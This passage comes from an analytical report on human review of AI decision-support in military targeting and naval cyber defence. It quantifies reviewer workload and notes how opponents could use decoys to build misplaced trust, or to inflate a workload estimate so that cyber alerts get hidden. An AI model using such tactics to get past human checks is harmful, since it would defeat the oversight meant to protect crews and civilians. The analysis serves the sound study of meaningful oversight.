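Scielzo and Lin also found that the quality of early advice shaped trust for the rest of a mission. When the advice changed from good to bad or from bad to good partway through, trust did not change significantly. That could produce automation bias after a good start and aversion after a bad one. An opponent could exploit this by sending decoys that the software easily recognises, then better ones once the operator trusts the software.

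The finding about early advice needs to be replicated, partly because the paper describes two of its four missions inconsistently. In the text, the first of these missions began with good advice and ended with bad, and the second had bad advice throughout. In the table, the first had bad advice throughout, and the second had a mix that differs from the one the text gives for the first. The text fits the results better, because if the table were correct, one of the two missions with the highest trust would have had no good advice.

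The experiment also tried to vary workload by having some fishing boats turn hostile in two missions, which forced participants to fly around them. Scielzo and Lin found little clear effect and suspected that the boats were not demanding enough. The results therefore cannot show whether a seriously overloaded pilot would accept more bad advice. The pilots reported a greater general tendency to trust technology than the novices did (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5, p = 0.02), but they were also about 17 years older on average.

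### Choosing what a person should check

Checking everything can also do harm because reviewers make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show this for software that detects attacks on computer networks. Before any review, the software catches 98.4% of attacks and has a false-alarm rate of 14.3%. A human analyst then reviews some alerts and dismisses those that seem false.

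| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | False-alarm rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review removes almost all the false alarms, but more attacks get through because the analyst wrongly dismisses one genuine alert in ten. The calculation assumes that the analyst is as accurate when reviewing every alert as when reviewing an eighth of them, but a tired analyst would probably do worse. The figures also match random selection of alerts, so an analyst who concentrated on the doubtful ones should do better.

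The same arithmetic applies to battle plans. Suppose 97 of 100 plans are viable, and a reviewer catches two of the three bad ones but wrongly rejects one good plan in ten. The reviewer will then reject about 12 plans, of which ten are good. The review may still be worthwhile, since software can replace a rejected plan in a minute, while a bad plan might lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. Review would be much harder to justify if each rejection meant missing the only chance to stop a missile.

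A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what else is happening. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (September 2026), Conklin, Gao and North propose a way to account for this in cyber operations aboard a submarine. They present a design, with no participants or measured effects, and call their central claim a hypothesis.

Conklin and colleagues consider a sailor who helps track nearby vessels and plan weapon launches while also watching for cyberattacks on a network of nearly 1,000 devices. The software explains its alerts step by step, and the sailor is supposed to review the explanations. But some alerts need repairs that the crew cannot make at sea, and others never clear, so the sailor learns to ignore the display. They cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not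 deal with 67% of them.

Their system would estimate the sailor's workload from what the submarine is doing, without sensors on the body. A torpedo in the water or more than 15 tracked contacts would count as high workload. A separate estimate would cover the risk of a cyberattack, which rises when the submarine's external communications are active. Software would then choose one of four responses to each alert:

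- deal with it automatically and keep a record;
- show the sailor the riskiest step in the explanation;
- ask the sailor to check the whole explanation;
- send it to specialists on shore, if the submarine can communicate.

The software would show fewer low-value alerts when the sailor is busy, and show alerts more readily when the risk of attack is high. This resembles adaptive task sharing, except that the software adjusts how much the sailor has to check. Because the sailor might start approving everything without thought, Conklin and colleagues would make the sailor review a sample of alerts from time to time and would keep the hidden alerts for a later audit.

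An opponent might still manipulate the estimate. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals, such as how often the display changes, partly because an attacker could influence them. But they keep the number of contacts, which an enemy could raise with decoys. If the software then hid an alert that it had wrongly classified as unimportant, the decoys would have helped a cyberattack succeed. A test would need to show that the submarine's data predict when people review alerts badly, and that the system still works when an opponent knows its rules.

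### The dispute over approval at speed

Human approval protects others only if the person giving it has the time and information to refuse. People made the decisions to fire on the aircraft shot down in the Vincennes and Patriot disasters of 1988 and 2003. Some officers nonetheless see human approval as a lasting safeguard. Claude expects that a person will still have to decide that a plan is right even when software does much of the work, and Finney says a human will always make the final decision.

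An opinion article in The Cipher Brief uses Ukraine's experience to argue that human approval can become a formality. Ukraine's Avengers software analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People still validate the targets and decide which weapons to use. The article warns that exhausted analysts may "rubber-stamp" recommendations they have no time to examine. It also says this has already happened in Gaza, but gives no evidence.

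How carefully people can check 12,000 targets a week depends on the number of targets per reviewer. At ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 33 hours, but only superficially. At two minutes each, the work would take 400 hours, or ten people working 40 hours a week. Keeping reviewers busy less than 70% of the time would take about 14 people. An army could find 14 analysts for such an important job, although it would need more to cover sudden bursts of targets.

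Ukraine's shortage of people makes the worry more serious. According to the same article, its front-line units are at 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and one brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week. Ukraine may therefore have fewer people to review targets as the number of targets rises.

Better evidence would include how long analysts spend on each target and how often they reject one. A rejection rate close to zero could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking. Commanders could find out which by occasionally inserting a target they know is wrong, with a safeguard to prevent anyone from attacking it.

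The article also argues that requiring a person to approve each interception during a mass attack could lead to more military and civilian casualties. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor drone to find and destroy incoming Russian drones without such approval. The article gives no casualty figures, but the argument is plausible. If 40 drones arrive over four minutes and each approval takes ten seconds, one operator can approve only 24 interceptions in that time. Three operators could approve all 40 if the drones arrived fairly evenly, but they would fall behind if most came in the first minute.

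US policy already treats time-critical defence differently. A 2023 Pentagon directive permits systems that select and engage targets under human supervision for this purpose, including against mass attacks on bases. The case for such systems is strongest where there are no friendly aircraft, because a mistake would probably waste only an interceptor, and much weaker where friendly jets are returning to base.

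Before an attack, a commander can still decide where, when and against what kinds of object the interceptors may act. Deciding early gives the commander more time to think, but conditions can change afterwards. The crew of the Gettysburg wrongly believed that every friendly aircraft had landed, and a commander who made the same mistake might authorise interceptors to attack anything in the air.

The Cipher Brief article recommends keeping individual approval for slow, high-stakes decisions and using supervised autonomy for rapid defence. That seems reasonable for clear cases, but many of the decisions in the DASH experiments fall between these two categories. A planned strike on a fixed target can usually wait a few minutes for a check, but a mobile missile launcher may drive away in that time. For planned strikes, a commander could protect review time by limiting how many plans each reviewer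 receives. If a proper check takes three minutes and reviewers should be busy no more than 70% of the time, each can handle 14 plans an hour. Carrying out more strikes would require more reviewers or less checking.
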